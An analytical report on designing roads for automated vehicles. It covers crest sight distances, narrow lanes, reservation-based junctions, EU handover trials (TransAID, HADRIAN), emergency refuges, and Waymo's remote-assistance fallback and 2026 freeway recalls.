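The US standard sets the driver's eye height at 1.08 metres and the obstacle's height at 0.60 metres, which makes the bottom of the fraction 658. Where a 2% climb meets a 2% descent, the grade changes by 4%, so a driver who needs to see 214 metres ahead needs a curve 278 metres long.

The formula needs a small change for the automated car. Camacho Torregrosa, García and Llopis Castelló point out in *How to Incorporate Automated Vehicles on Road Safety Audits* that it applies only when the sight distance is shorter than the curve. The automated car's sight distance of 153 metres extends past the ends of the curve onto the straight slopes, so the formula becomes *L* = 2*S* − 658/*A*. This gives a length of 141 metres, about half that of the crest needed for a human driver.

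A person driving over that shorter crest would also see 153 metres ahead. For this distance and the 2.5-second reaction time, the stopping formula gives a safe speed of about 89 km/h. At 110 km/h, the same driver would hit a stationary obstacle at about 73 km/h.

Someone who has just taken over may do worse. If she needs three seconds, close to the average takeover time in experiments, her stopping distance exceeds even the human standard by 15 metres and she hits the obstacle at about 37 km/h, compared with about 82 km/h on the shorter crest. Existing roads therefore don't fully protect a returning driver, but the human standard makes the collision much less severe.

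These calculations keep the viewpoint at the height of a driver's eyes. If designers also relied on a roof sensor 1.8 metres up, the curve could shrink to about 81 metres. The sensor would still have a sight distance of 153 metres, but the driver would see only 123 metres ahead, and her safe speed would fall to about 78 km/h.

Other requirements may rule out curves this short. The Greek rules, for example, set a minimum length so that the road does not appear to bend abruptly. At 110 km/h that minimum is 220 metres, which would allow less than half of the reduction from 278 metres to 141. In dips, where the view matters less to an automated car, drainage and passengers' comfort would limit the reduction instead.

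### Whether the lost distance matters in practice

Many drivers would stop in time on the shorter crest. In the National Academies' figures for unexpected obstacles in good visibility, drivers took 1.6 seconds to react and braked at 5.4 m/s² on a surface with good grip. At 110 km/h, they would need 135 metres to stop. In poor visibility, however, drivers can take five seconds or more to react, and would cover the whole 153 metres before braking. The standard is meant to protect drivers in such conditions, and a driver who has just looked up from a film is probably more like them than like an alert driver in daylight.

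Crashes may be more common where drivers cannot see far ahead. On the freeways that Savolainen and colleagues examined, stretches with sight distances of 151 metres or less had 0.43 crashes per million vehicle-miles, compared with 0.25 on stretches with the longest sight distances. Beyond about 200 metres, more distance made no clear difference. These rates are not adjusted for other problems, such as tight bends, that often occur where the view is poor. On other roads, the pattern was much less regular.

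Sharper crests could also cause takeovers. Camacho Torregrosa and colleagues drove a 2017 BMW with a Level 2 system over 42 crests on straight stretches of road in Spain. The driver had to take control on 18 of them, most of which were sharp. Wherever the system failed, its camera could see the lane markings for less than three seconds ahead, and the shortest view it handled was 2.5 seconds. By the same geometry, a camera one metre above the road would see the markings about 3.9 seconds ahead on the 278-metre crest at 110 km/h, but only 2.7 seconds ahead on the 141-metre one. This car might therefore have handed over control on a crest designed for automation, where the driver couldn't see far enough to stop.

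The BMW test used one model of car, and newer systems have better sensing. A computer simulation in *Sight Distance of Automated Vehicle Considering Highway Vertical* found that crests did not put lidar at a disadvantage compared with dips or constant slopes. But the BMW test is unusually direct evidence that automation can reach its limits at particular features of a road. The researchers tested the car in daylight on dry, well-marked roads, so poor conditions cannot explain the failures. On most bends with a radius under 500 metres, the car also could not keep steering at the bend's design speed.

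### Taking over in a narrow lane

A car has about 35 centimetres to spare on each side in a 2.5-metre lane, compared with 95 in a 3.7-metre lane. If its automated steering fails at 110 km/h on a bend with a one-kilometre radius, it reaches the line after about 0.9 seconds in the narrower lane, instead of 1.4. Few drivers could respond that quickly unless they were already holding the wheel. Even after taking over, they might not keep within the lines, since drivers who took over on a gentle bend in the 1990s simulator drifted by roughly half a metre or more.

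Narrow lanes may also wear out sooner. Farah describes a computer model in which Chen, Balieu and Kringos found that ruts could form faster when cars follow almost identical wheel paths, but that higher speeds would counteract this. The overall effect on wear depends on the road and its traffic. Carsten and Kulmala suggested programming cars to spread out across the lane, but that would use the width that designers hope to remove.

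### Junctions without traffic lights

The best-known design for a signal-free junction comes from the computer scientists Dresner and Stone, who published it in 2008. As *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) explains, a program called an intersection manager gives each car a reservation for certain space at a certain time. A crossing works roughly like this:

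1. An approaching car radios the manager with its speed, its arrival time and the path it wants to take.
2. The manager checks whether another car has already reserved any part of that path for the same moment.
3. If the path is free, the manager confirms the reservation. If not, the car slows down and asks again.
4. The car crosses at exactly the agreed time, while other cars pass just ahead of it and just behind.

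At 50 km/h, a five-metre car clears the path of a crossing car in about half a second, and the manager can then assign the same patch of road to another car. A person driving by hand could not use such a slot, because she could not see it and arriving one second late would put her 14 metres from her assigned position.

A takeover on the approach would be worse. Suppose the automation fails 40 metres before the junction. The car could have stopped itself in about 35 metres. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react reaches the brake with five metres left, crosses space that other cars have reserved, and stops about 23 metres past the entrance. Only the other cars could prevent a collision.

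*Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) describes Dresner and Stone's finding that delays fell drastically compared with traffic lights. That result came from simulations with balanced traffic and only automated vehicles. Later researchers added auctions in which cars bid for the right to cross, and *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* also assumes that every vehicle is automated.

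Dresner and Stone also designed a version for mixed traffic that keeps the traffic lights, which people obey as they do now. The manager treats the paths from every green lane as occupied, since a person might drive along them. An automated car facing a red light can still cross if it gets a reservation that avoids those paths. Showing green to one lane at a time leaves more space for these reservations.

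This arrangement protects human drivers because they never have to keep to a time slot. But the more space the manager sets aside for them, the less it can offer automated cars, and the more the junction works like an ordinary one. A car that hands control to its driver on the approach would also have to cancel its reservation and leave the driver enough distance to see the light and stop. *Technical Report* (2022), which documents a simulator for mixed traffic, notes that research since 2008 has typically ignored human-driven vehicles, relied on simplistic simulations or failed to use existing traffic controls.

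### A road that nobody drives on

Supporters of machine-only roads can reply that if a road admits only Level 4 cars, and every one can stop itself, nobody takes over. Sight distances based on human reactions then protect no one, and the speed at which a person could safely drive over a sharp crest does not matter. This reply is sound for a road with no human drivers, so the question is how long a real road could stay that way.

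Breakdowns are manageable. A car that stops just beyond a crest becomes an obstacle, and the cars behind it have to stop within the distance they can see. If fog or dirt weakens their sensors, they can slow down before the crest, probably more reliably than people would. Radio warnings would help, but *The automated driver as a new road user* (2020) notes that they cannot help the first car to reach an unreported obstacle. Washburn and Washburn, whose report Farah summarises, argued that cars' ability to communicate would not justify changing the road's shape, because the connection might fail. Someone also has to collect the broken-down car and its passengers, which requires room beside the lane and so uses up some of the space that narrower lanes and shoulders would save.

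Ambulances and fire engines may still have human drivers long after ordinary cars no longer do. On a sharp crest they could slow down, or the operator could stop other traffic. Dresner and Stone gave emergency vehicles priority by granting reservations only to cars in the lanes those vehicles were using, which clears the way ahead of them. Narrow lanes are a harder problem. European rules allow lorries to be 2.55 metres wide, and large fire engines are about as wide, so neither fits in a 2.5-metre lane. Hayeri's team kept some clear space for emergencies and maintenance, but less than roads have now.

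This reply fails in mixed traffic, because even one person driving at 110 km/h needs the full human sight distance. The crest therefore has to be just as long when 99% of cars are automated as when none are. *Autonomous Vehicles and Vertical Road Design* acknowledges this, and describes its savings as an upper bound that the presence of human drivers would probably prevent during a long transition. Even a road without human drivers may have other people on it. Sen and Roesler (2021), in *Human-centered geometric design of roads using an autonomous vehicle problem*, asked 13 teams of engineering students to design a road for fully automated cars and human cyclists. All the teams changed the lane width and sight distance, but they also separated the cyclists from the cars.

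A less obvious problem is that a road built for machine reflexes could become outdated even if no human drives on it. A hill may keep its shape for many decades, while cars and their sensors change every few years. Suppose engineers build the 81-metre crest for cars with sensors 1.8 metres up, and manufacturers later move the main sensor to the bumper, 45 centimetres above the road. Those cars would have a sight distance of only 93 metres and, even with half-second reactions, would have to slow to about 85 km/h.

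How easily a road authority can reverse a change matters as much as how much money the change saves. If narrow lanes turn out badly, a road crew can repaint them, as long as the pavement is still wide enough. If a junction has kept its traffic lights, the authority can switch them back on. Undoing a sharp crest, however, means rebuilding the hill. A sharp crest also saves money mainly when it is part of the original construction, so the authority would have to commit to it before knowing which vehicles would use the road. That might be acceptable for a private freight road with a single operator, but it is unwise for a public motorway.

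### What road agencies advise

Official design advice in the United States still assumes a human driver. FHWA says designers should provide stopping sight distance along the entire length of every road, because an obstacle could be anywhere. For more complicated places, AASHTO's *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets* (2019) gives longer decision sight distances. Neither rule makes an exception for stretches where most cars drive themselves.

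Agencies have been more interested in changes that help both human and automated drivers. FHWA's *Impacts of Automated Vehicles on Highway Infrastructure* (2021) set out to improve how automation performs "without sacrificing the needs of human drivers". It emphasizes more uniform and better-maintained road markings. Clearer lines might have helped both the Tesla at Mountain View and people driving past the same gore at night, while a sharper crest would not help a person or a camera.

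In *Infrastructure requirements for the safe operation of automated vehicles*, Tengilimoglu, Carsten and Wadud (2023) surveyed 168 specialists in 29 countries about roads for Level 4 cars. They found no consensus on how to restrict where the cars operate, and some respondents preferred to wait for the technology to mature before changing the roads. Authorities can reasonably delay earthworks, but Level 2 cars already use their roads, and they could learn where those cars fail. Camacho Torregrosa and colleagues propose adding such checks to road safety audits, which look for hazards before they cause crashes. An auditor who found that cars regularly handed back control on a particular crest could recommend a lower speed limit or an earlier warning, neither of which requires earthworks.

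## TransAID and HADRIAN: European trials of roads that manage the handover

Road authorities cannot remove every place where automation reaches its limits. Roadworks, for example, are unavoidable and bring lane closures, merges and temporary markings. Two EU-funded research projects, TransAID and HADRIAN, tried to change where and how drivers take over near such places without changing the shape of the road.

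### Many handovers in one place

Suppose roadworks close one lane of a motorway, and many of the approaching cars have Level 3 systems that can't drive through the works. These systems all reach their limit at the same spot, so the drivers take over within a few hundred metres of each other, just before they have to merge. TransAID called such a stretch a transition area. *Cooperative Automated Driving for managing Transition Areas and the Operational Design Domain* (Vreeswijk, Wijbenga and Schindler, 2020) says a road authority can manage one by trying to prevent handovers, support the ones it can't prevent, or spread them out so that they don't coincide.

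The researchers mostly used SUMO, a program that simulates individual vehicles in traffic, and began with handovers that had no help from the road. According to Wijbenga (2020), in *Meta-analysis of the results*, the handovers themselves barely disturbed traffic. Cars disrupted it when they opened a larger gap to the vehicle in front while waiting for their drivers. If ten cars in a row each add one second to their gap, the tenth has to drop back by ten seconds, and so does every car behind it. The disruption grew with the share of automated cars and the number of handovers close together. Cars that stopped in their lane because nobody took over also held up traffic.

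The evidence that clustered handovers are dangerous is weaker. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, the simulations proved that handovers harm safety, but Wijbenga calls the safety results inconclusive. Wijbenga's more cautious reading is better. The researchers counted an event as safety-critical whenever two vehicles were less than three seconds from colliding. Most of these events involved one car following another, and the simulation's car-following formula did not fully account for how braking distance grows with speed, so some of the events may be artefacts. The researchers also had little data on how people drive after a handover, and based their simulated drivers on published studies and one existing database.

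### What the road can do about it

One of TransAID's cases was a city street with three lanes, two of them blocked by roadworks. A person would see that traffic was going round in the bus lane, but an automated car might have only the rule that bus lanes are off limits, and so hand control back or stop. *Assessment of Traffic Management Procedures in Transition Areas* (Lücken and Schwamborn, 2021) describes the remedy, in which a roadside radio unit sends approaching cars a path through the bus lane every two seconds. Another unit, 320 metres further on, sends automated cars a request to leave larger gaps when others need to merge.

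Some handovers are unavoidable, such as those before a zone where automated driving is not allowed. A traffic control centre can give each car a different place to hand over. One driver might take over two kilometres before the zone and the next driver 200 metres later, which gives the car in front time to close its extra gap before the car behind opens one.

If a driver does not respond, the car needs somewhere to stop. Where roadworks close the left lane, the last stretch of that lane before the works is often empty, so the researchers had the car stop there and kept the other lane clear.

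| Measure | Where the researchers simulated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Path through the bus lane | City street with roadworks | 45–70% fewer safety-critical events, and no change in traffic flow |
| Speed advice and controlled entry | Motorway on-ramp | Fewer handovers and slightly slower traffic, but no benefit in congestion |
| Separate lanes for automated cars | Two motorways joining | Mostly no better than doing nothing |
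| Handovers spread along the road | Motorway before a no-automation zone | Much smoother traffic |
| Stopping place in the closed lane | Two-lane road with roadworks | Better flow and safety, except in congestion |
| Spread handovers and roadside stopping places | City street | Better flow and safety overall, but more cars had to stop themselves |

Each result is an average of ten runs. The team repeated the runs for three mixes of vehicles and three or four levels of traffic. The mix strongly affected the results. In the bus-lane case, the benefit was largest in light traffic with many automated cars. Where two motorways joined, separate lanes let more vehicles through only when the share of automated cars was high, but average speeds and safety then got slightly worse.

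The early simulations assumed perfect radio communication. When Lücken and Schwamborn added lost and delayed messages to the bus-lane case, no car in any run issued a takeover request. This is good evidence that the path would reach cars in time. The simulated cars always accepted the path, so the result doesn't show whether real cars would.

Earlier warning can also make traffic worse. MANTRA, a European project on how automation affects the work of road operators, simulated slow maintenance vehicles, including a work zone moving at 15 km/h. When automated cars received its position and advice to change lanes, all types of vehicle were delayed, mainly because drivers without automation could not always merge into the faster lane. Traffic flowed best when the automated cars got no message and relied on their own sensors. In TransAID's tests, too, a car changed lanes as soon as it received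 a message about a blockage, before the people in it could see why. In heavy traffic, using both lanes up to the closure and then merging in turn would often be better.

### On the test track

The TransAID team then built the system with cameras, roadside radios and prototype automated cars, and got every measure working on two German test tracks. Most of the problems involved timing. In one test, a queue spilled back from an exit, and cars were supposed to join it on the emergency lane. The radio unit was too far downstream, so the car sometimes received the message late, changed lanes sharply and braked hard. Some roadside equipment also took about a second to turn a camera image into advice, which is acceptable for a fixed closure but slow for a gap in moving traffic.

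The bus-lane test went smoothly partly because the same unit sent both the warning about the roadworks and the path around them. A car that received information about the roadworks earlier, for example from a digital map, might prompt its driver to take over before the path arrived.

The tests of stopping places were more encouraging. A car that received only a message that automation had to end stopped in the main lane far more often than one that also received the exact position of a free space. When the position arrived very late, the car sometimes stopped at an angle, but it still left the main lane clear.

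Only one TransAID test took place on a public road, at a motorway merge in the Netherlands. The merging car had no automation. Its driver received a recommended speed and always reached the gap. This was a fair test of the roadside cameras and the advice, but it involved no handover, so the project has no results from drivers taking over in real traffic.

### Telling the driver how long automation will last

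HADRIAN concentrated on the driver. A Level 3 car's map can show where the motorway ends, but not that a crew closed a lane this morning. In HADRIAN's system, roadside units send the car such information, which it uses to show the driver three durations: how long automated driving should last on this trip, how much of it remains, and, after a takeover request, how many seconds are left to take over. *Trustworthy Automated Driving through Increased Predictability* (Moertl, Santuccio and colleagues, 2022) compares the countdown to the announcement on a train before it reaches a station. The final count of seconds is meant to discourage drivers from grabbing the wheel before they are ready. This fits the takeover experiments, in which drivers with more notice used some of it to check their surroundings.

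They planned a field test on the A2 motorway near Graz, Austria, with drives of about 12 kilometres. In some scenarios, a message about a closed lane or a tyre on the road would let the car change lanes by itself and stay at Level 3. In others, the car would have to hand control to the driver, either at a point announced from the start or because of unexpected roadworks. Level 3 drivers would get 15 seconds' notice, 50% longer than the UN minimum. Level 2 drivers would get at least five seconds' notice before a stretch with damaged lane markings.

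For safety, a trained driver sat at the wheel. The twelve participants sat in the front passenger seat, asked for the automation to be switched on, and tried to imagine that they were driving. They compared the system with a more basic automated car. CORDIS reports that HADRIAN's three demonstration vehicles had 32 participants in total, and that the demonstrations confirmed the project's main ideas: longer notice can make automation more acceptable and seem more useful, displays that adapt to the driver can make handovers safer, and tutoring can improve drivers' skills.

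The finding about acceptance is believable, since a passenger can judge whether a countdown is useful. But a passenger cannot take over, so the Graz test could not measure how well anyone drove after doing so. Each drive would also have lasted only about six minutes at 120 km/h, too short for someone to become absorbed in a film. An earlier simulator study that Moertl and colleagues cite provides better evidence on safety. In that study, drivers who knew how long the automation would last were more likely to look around safely.

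A countdown might make unplanned handovers harder. A driver who reads that she has twelve minutes left comes to count on them, so a request after two minutes may surprise her more than if she had seen no countdown. The Graz scenarios included an unexpected handover, but they couldn't show whether this happens because nobody in the passenger seat was able to take the wheel.

### Refuges for cars whose drivers do not respond

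UN rules require a Level 3 car to stop itself if the driver ignores a takeover request, but how safely it can stop depends on the road. García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues worked out dimensions for two kinds of stopping place in *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles*, a study from Valencia published in April 2026. The stopping places are meant mainly for Level 4 cars, but cars at lower levels could use them too.

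An emergency refuge lane runs beside the hard shoulder and holds several cars in a row. An arriving car slows to 30 km/h on the shoulder, passes any parked cars and steers into the next free space. To work out how long each space should be, the researchers had three people drive their own cars past a parked car and stop in front of it, ten times at each of three speeds. The longest car, a BMW, stopped on average 5.05 metres beyond the parked car when it approached at 30 km/h. It was still off-centre in the lane, and the researchers estimated that it needed another 3.02 metres to straighten up. Adding the car's length of 4.82 metres gives 12.9 metres, so they recommend at least 13.

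That figure is close to the average, so it is too short for many stops. If the results follow a normal distribution, between 30 and 45% of the stops from 30 km/h needed more than 13 metres, depending on the car. A car that overruns its space extends into the next one. People did all the driving in this experiment, and the researchers accept that a car with failed sensors may need more room.

The refuge lane should be at least 2.5 metres wide, and preferably 3, with a taper of at least 8 metres at each end. A lane with three 13-metre spaces is therefore about 3 × 13 + 2 × 8 = 55 metres long, plus room for a tow truck. The shoulder before the refuge also has to be clear for about 150 metres so that a car can slow from 120 to 30 km/h at 3.4 m/s². A car leaving the refuge needs a further stretch of shoulder to get back up to speed.

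A safe harbour is a small car park inside an interchange, between the exit ramp and the entrance ramp. Its central lane is at least 10 metres from the main carriageway, usually with a barrier in between. Cars park on both sides of this lane, at 60 to 70 degrees to it. At a smaller angle, fewer cars fit and they have to reverse further before their rear radar can detect traffic, while a larger angle makes parking harder. A space of width *w* at angle *θ* takes up *w*/sin *θ* along the lane, so a 2.5-metre space at 60 degrees takes up 2.9 metres.

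The number of spaces depends mostly on how far apart the ramps are. If the entrance ramp joins the motorway 200 metres after the exit ramp leaves it, and both ramps have a radius of 100 metres, each ramp takes up about 44 metres before it is far enough from the motorway. Cars need another 25 metres to stop and 20 metres to set off. This leaves 68 metres, enough for 23 spaces on each side. There is room for only 12 spaces in total if the ramps are 150 metres apart, the US minimum, and for none if they are 125 metres apart, the Spanish minimum.

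García and colleagues propose no standard distance between refuges, and say that nobody will know how many are needed until Level 4 cars are common. The distance matters because a car has to reach the refuge without a driver's help, and perhaps with failing sensors. If refuges were two kilometres apart, a car driving along the shoulder at 30 km/h could take four minutes to reach one. TransAID's researchers could not decide whether such a car should crawl, which endangers faster traffic, or keep up its speed, which seems unwise when nobody is available to take over.

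The study has no cost estimates either. A refuge lane often fits on land the authority already owns, although builders may have to move ditches and barriers. It works only beside a wide, continuous shoulder, so it does not suit the roads that most need a refuge, such as the Philadelphia work zone. Safe harbours also face a legal obstacle, because many design standards prohibit extra access points along ramps. Either one would be hard to justify only for rare failures of automation, but easier to justify if ordinary broken-down cars could use it too, as they already use the single-car emergency areas on some English motorways.

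### Moving the handover or removing the feature

An authority that knows drivers take over badly at a certain place can move the handover or change the road there. Moving the handover means starting it early, because with 15 seconds' notice and up to 40 seconds for the driver to settle back into driving, a car at 120 km/h can cover up to 1.8 kilometres. Even the idealised radio in TransAID's simulations reached only 1.5 kilometres, so a single unit at the roadworks would not be enough, and the authority would need another unit upstream or a mobile network.

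This is still far cheaper than rebuilding a junction, and the authority can change it overnight. For roadworks, it is often the only option besides simplifying the temporary layout. It also helps drivers at difficult places that nobody intends to rebuild, such as a confusing interchange that is otherwise safe enough.

However, an authority can move only the handovers that someone can foresee. At Mountain View, the Tesla steered into the gore without issuing a takeover request, so there was no handover to move. Removing a bad road feature can help even when the automation fails without warning. So if a place also causes crashes among ordinary drivers, the authority should fix it where it can afford to, and use early handovers in the meantime.

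Moving a handover also depends on accurate, current data. Suppose a crew extends a lane closure 500 metres upstream and nobody updates the message. A driver who should have had 40 seconds to settle before reaching the closure now has 25. If the crew goes home early and the message stays on, cars hand over for no reason, and drivers may start to ignore the requests. Messages can also get lost. In TransAID's first round of simulations, a few runs went badly because a roadside unit sent an instruction only once and the car did not receive it. Repeating the message until the car confirms it would solve that problem.

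### Who should supply the data

In *Safe Automated Driving Needs Smarter Roads*, a column published by the Forum of European Road Safety Research Institutes, Deublein (2026) argues that public authorities must decide who is responsible for data quality and how cars learn about temporary changes. Deublein, who works for the Swiss Council for Accident Prevention but was writing in a personal capacity, does not say who should be responsible. Deublein also warns against paying for digital systems by neglecting the physical road. That is a risk here because sending a message about worn lane lines costs less than repainting them but helps only the cars that receive it.

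The road authorities that TransAID consulted generally welcomed supporting automated cars. Vreeswijk and colleagues report that the authorities said they would need better sensors, computers and communications, and that it made sense to start with motorways. Cities wanted carmakers to tell them where and when their systems stop working. TransAID's measures need that information too, since a control centre cannot plan handovers well without knowing how much notice each car gives its driver. But carmakers have been reluctant to let road infrastructure command their cars, and in TransAID's design a car can reject the advice it receives.

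The project proposed a trusted intermediary, which authorities might make compulsory. It would collect data from road authorities and carmakers, identify transition areas and send the results to both. This arrangement seems sensible because the authority and its contractors know about a planned closure before any car can detect it, while carmakers know where their cars keep handing back control. The contractor would also have to report when the cones actually move, because a schedule drawn up a week earlier may be wrong by then.

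The go-between would not settle who is liable for a mistake. If a car stays in automated mode because a message wrongly says that a lane is open, the carmaker can blame the data, and the authority can reply that the car should have checked with its own sensors. Vreeswijk and colleagues recognised that relying on outside data would raise such questions, but TransAID did not resolve them.

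## Waymo's driverless cars: replacing the driver as fallback

Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, stopped relying on drivers as a fallback more than a decade ago because it doubted they could take over safely. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4 cars that carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so the company has had to find other ways to do the fallback driver's job.

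### The employees who stopped watching

Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes the tests behind the decision. In autumn 2012, Google let employees from outside the project use its automated Lexus cars for the freeway part of their commutes. The employees merged by hand, settled into one lane and switched on the automation, which would now be called Level 2. They signed forms promising to pay attention the whole time and knew a camera was filming them.

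The volunteers found their commutes less tiring, but they didn't keep watching the road. One turned round while the car was going 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. According to Business Insider, another fell asleep at about 55 mph, and Google ended the project. The company considered ways to keep drivers engaged, then decided to build cars that would need no human intervention. It also wanted to serve people who cannot drive.

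Waymo does not report how many volunteers took part or how often they looked away, and it now sells the alternative. Its account also makes takeovers look slower than they are by citing a 2015 study for NHTSA in which some people took up to 17 seconds to take control. This is probably the test-track study that Schwarz and colleagues describe, in which drivers took that long only when the warning included a countdown.

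Even so, the volunteers' behaviour fits later research on Level 2 driving. They also had more reason than most drivers to be careful, since they were on camera at their employer's request. The tests are weaker evidence about Level 3, where the driver is allowed to look away. Google objected to Level 3 because a driver who takes back control may not understand the traffic well enough to make the right decision.

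Better automation could make that problem worse, as Bainbridge's last irony suggests. DSHR's Blog (2026) repeats a thought experiment about a car that needs its driver only once in 15,000 miles. A typical owner would take over less than once a year, and perhaps 50 times in a lifetime.

### What does the driver's job now

Waymo has divided the fallback driver's job between the car and several groups of staff.

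| Problem | What replaces the driver |
|---|---|
| A part fails | Backup systems for functions such as steering and braking |
| The car cannot safely continue | The software brings the car to a minimal risk condition |
| The software cannot interpret the scene | A remote agent looks through the car's cameras and gives advice |
| The car is stuck | A worker travels to it and gets into the driver's seat |

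The roadside worker is still a human taking over from automation, but the car is stationary. The worker can look around for a minute before moving off, so the takeover has no time budget. It does involve a delay, and the car may be in the way until the worker arrives. On a help page, Waymo tells passengers to expect someone within a few minutes. Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, writes that Waymo's cars repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles in San Francisco.

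### Remote advice and remote driving

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares remote assistance to phoning a friend. If the software cannot tell whether a lorry unloading in a narrow street is parked or about to move, the car can send a question to an agent, who looks at live video and replies. The question is often multiple choice, according to a company statement quoted in The Autopian's *A Lot Of The Reactions To Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention*. The software decides whether to use the advice, and it steers and brakes throughout.

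A remote driver would steer and brake over a radio link. At 65 mph, a half-second delay in the video would put the car about 15 metres ahead of where the driver saw it. Delayed advice to a car that drives itself is much less dangerous, as long as the car can wait safely for it, which is usually easier in a side street than on a freeway.

Waymo's staffing also suggests that agents do very little of the driving. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February, for 3,000 cars that covered more than four million miles a week. That is about 340 miles for every hour an agent worked. Some of the 70 belong to a team in the United States that deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions.

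Phil Koopman, a safety researcher, thinks the company's distinction is too sharp. He argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the agents are drivers "in a very real sense", though they don't fully operate the car remotely, and that this raises questions about their qualifications. Waymo requires the agents to hold driving licences and checks their driving records.

Both descriptions can be right, because an agent who never touches the steering can still influence where the car goes. If the agent wrongly advises that a lane is open and the software accepts the advice, the mistake contributes to what the car does and to any crash that results. How much this matters depends on how often the software rejects bad advice, and the company's statements don't include a figure.

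### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. Baron reports that Pierre Kreitmann, an engineering director, noted at the time that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds and that roadworks and police activity can be different there. Roadworks and police activity both caused trouble within a year.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, covers the events of April and May. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* summarise the filings about the autumn.

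| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned roadworks in Phoenix, six times in all | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Paused freeway driving, recalled 3,871 cars, and began to resume on 25 June |
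| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars entered closed lanes | Tightened its limits on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes | Added restrictions on 10 and 11 November |

Two incidents in early November led the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to act. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder as it tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

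On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The company paused freeway rides everywhere the same day, according to Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. It filed a recall covering 4,488 cars on 19 November. At the end of the month, it was still working on a permanent remedy and keeping the cars off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

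The replacements for the driver did not keep the cars out of the closed lanes. Remote agents respond to requests from the software, and software that does not recognise a closure will not request help or stop because of it. Waymo's summer remedy let remote staff help more after a car had entered a work zone, which could shorten an incursion but not prevent it. The Tesla at Mountain View also failed without a takeover request, so a fallback that depends on a request from the automation has the same weakness whether the person is in the car or in an office.

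Someone watching the road from the driver's seat would probably have prevented most of these incidents, because people generally understand cones and a line of patrol cars, even if they rarely see them. Elliot Slade, a passenger in May, seems to have understood them. He told CBS News, in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, that he had seen construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up. He had no way to take over. But Slade may have been looking up because the car was behaving strangely, and the BlueCruise crashes show how little a person in the driver's seat helps when looking at something else.

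Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes eleven times in six weeks. People do this too, and judging whether the cars did it more often would require their freeway mileage and a count of human errors at similar closures. It is more worrying that the same kind of mistake came back a few months after a software update meant to correct it.

Waymo's cars also share software, so they can all make the same mistake. Seven went wrong on the same day, whereas if one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next will probably get it right. Shared software makes corrections faster too. Waymo had restricted all 4,488 cars by 11 November, while changing the habits of that many human drivers would take longer than a week.

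During the pause, Waymo is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. It has returned to a human fallback on freeways, where Google first gave one up. The specialists are paid to watch the road, whereas the volunteers in 2012 were commuting to work.

### A police officer hidden by traffic

The other recall filed on 19 November concerns a collision in May. According to Tiền Phong, an officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car moved off without a signal and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

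Most drivers would know that an officer who has disappeared behind a bus is still there. The software had interpreted the signal correctly but did not keep following it. The case also shows that stopping does not make a car safe if the software starts it again too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus set off before its lights had stopped flashing or its stop arm had folded away.

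### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic signals, and Waymo's cars had trouble without them. CBS News says the robotaxis shut down, and eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* says the company had to take them off the road. Human drivers in California are supposed to treat a junction with a dark signal as an all-way stop.

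Stopping and waiting for help is a reasonable fallback for one car in a quiet street. It works much less well when many cars stop at once, because they block junctions for everyone, including the staff coming to move them.

Remote assistance has the same difficulty. Suppose 70 agents are on duty and 500 cars each need 30 seconds of an agent's time at a dark traffic signal. Only the number of agents is a real figure; the other numbers are invented. The last car gets its answer after about four minutes. If every car reaches another dark signal every two minutes, the cars make 250 requests a minute, but the agents can answer only 140, so the queue keeps growing. Software that needed no advice at dark signals would avoid the queue.

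A driver in each car would also avoid a shortage of help, since the number of fallback drivers would rise with the number of cars. A remote team is efficient because cars rarely need help at the same time. During power cuts, floods and earthquakes, however, many cars need help at once, so the company has to plan its staffing for those days as well as average ones.

### The injury-crash record

Waymo (2026) reports that its driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The figure covers more than 270 million miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, up to the end of June 2026. The reported difference is 841 crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo's cars and about 1,025 for human drivers.

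The comparison follows a method that Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, applied to the first 56.7 million miles:

1. Count every crash involving a driverless Waymo in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault.
2. Work out the human rate from police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways.
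3. Raise the human rate, because police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes.
4. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

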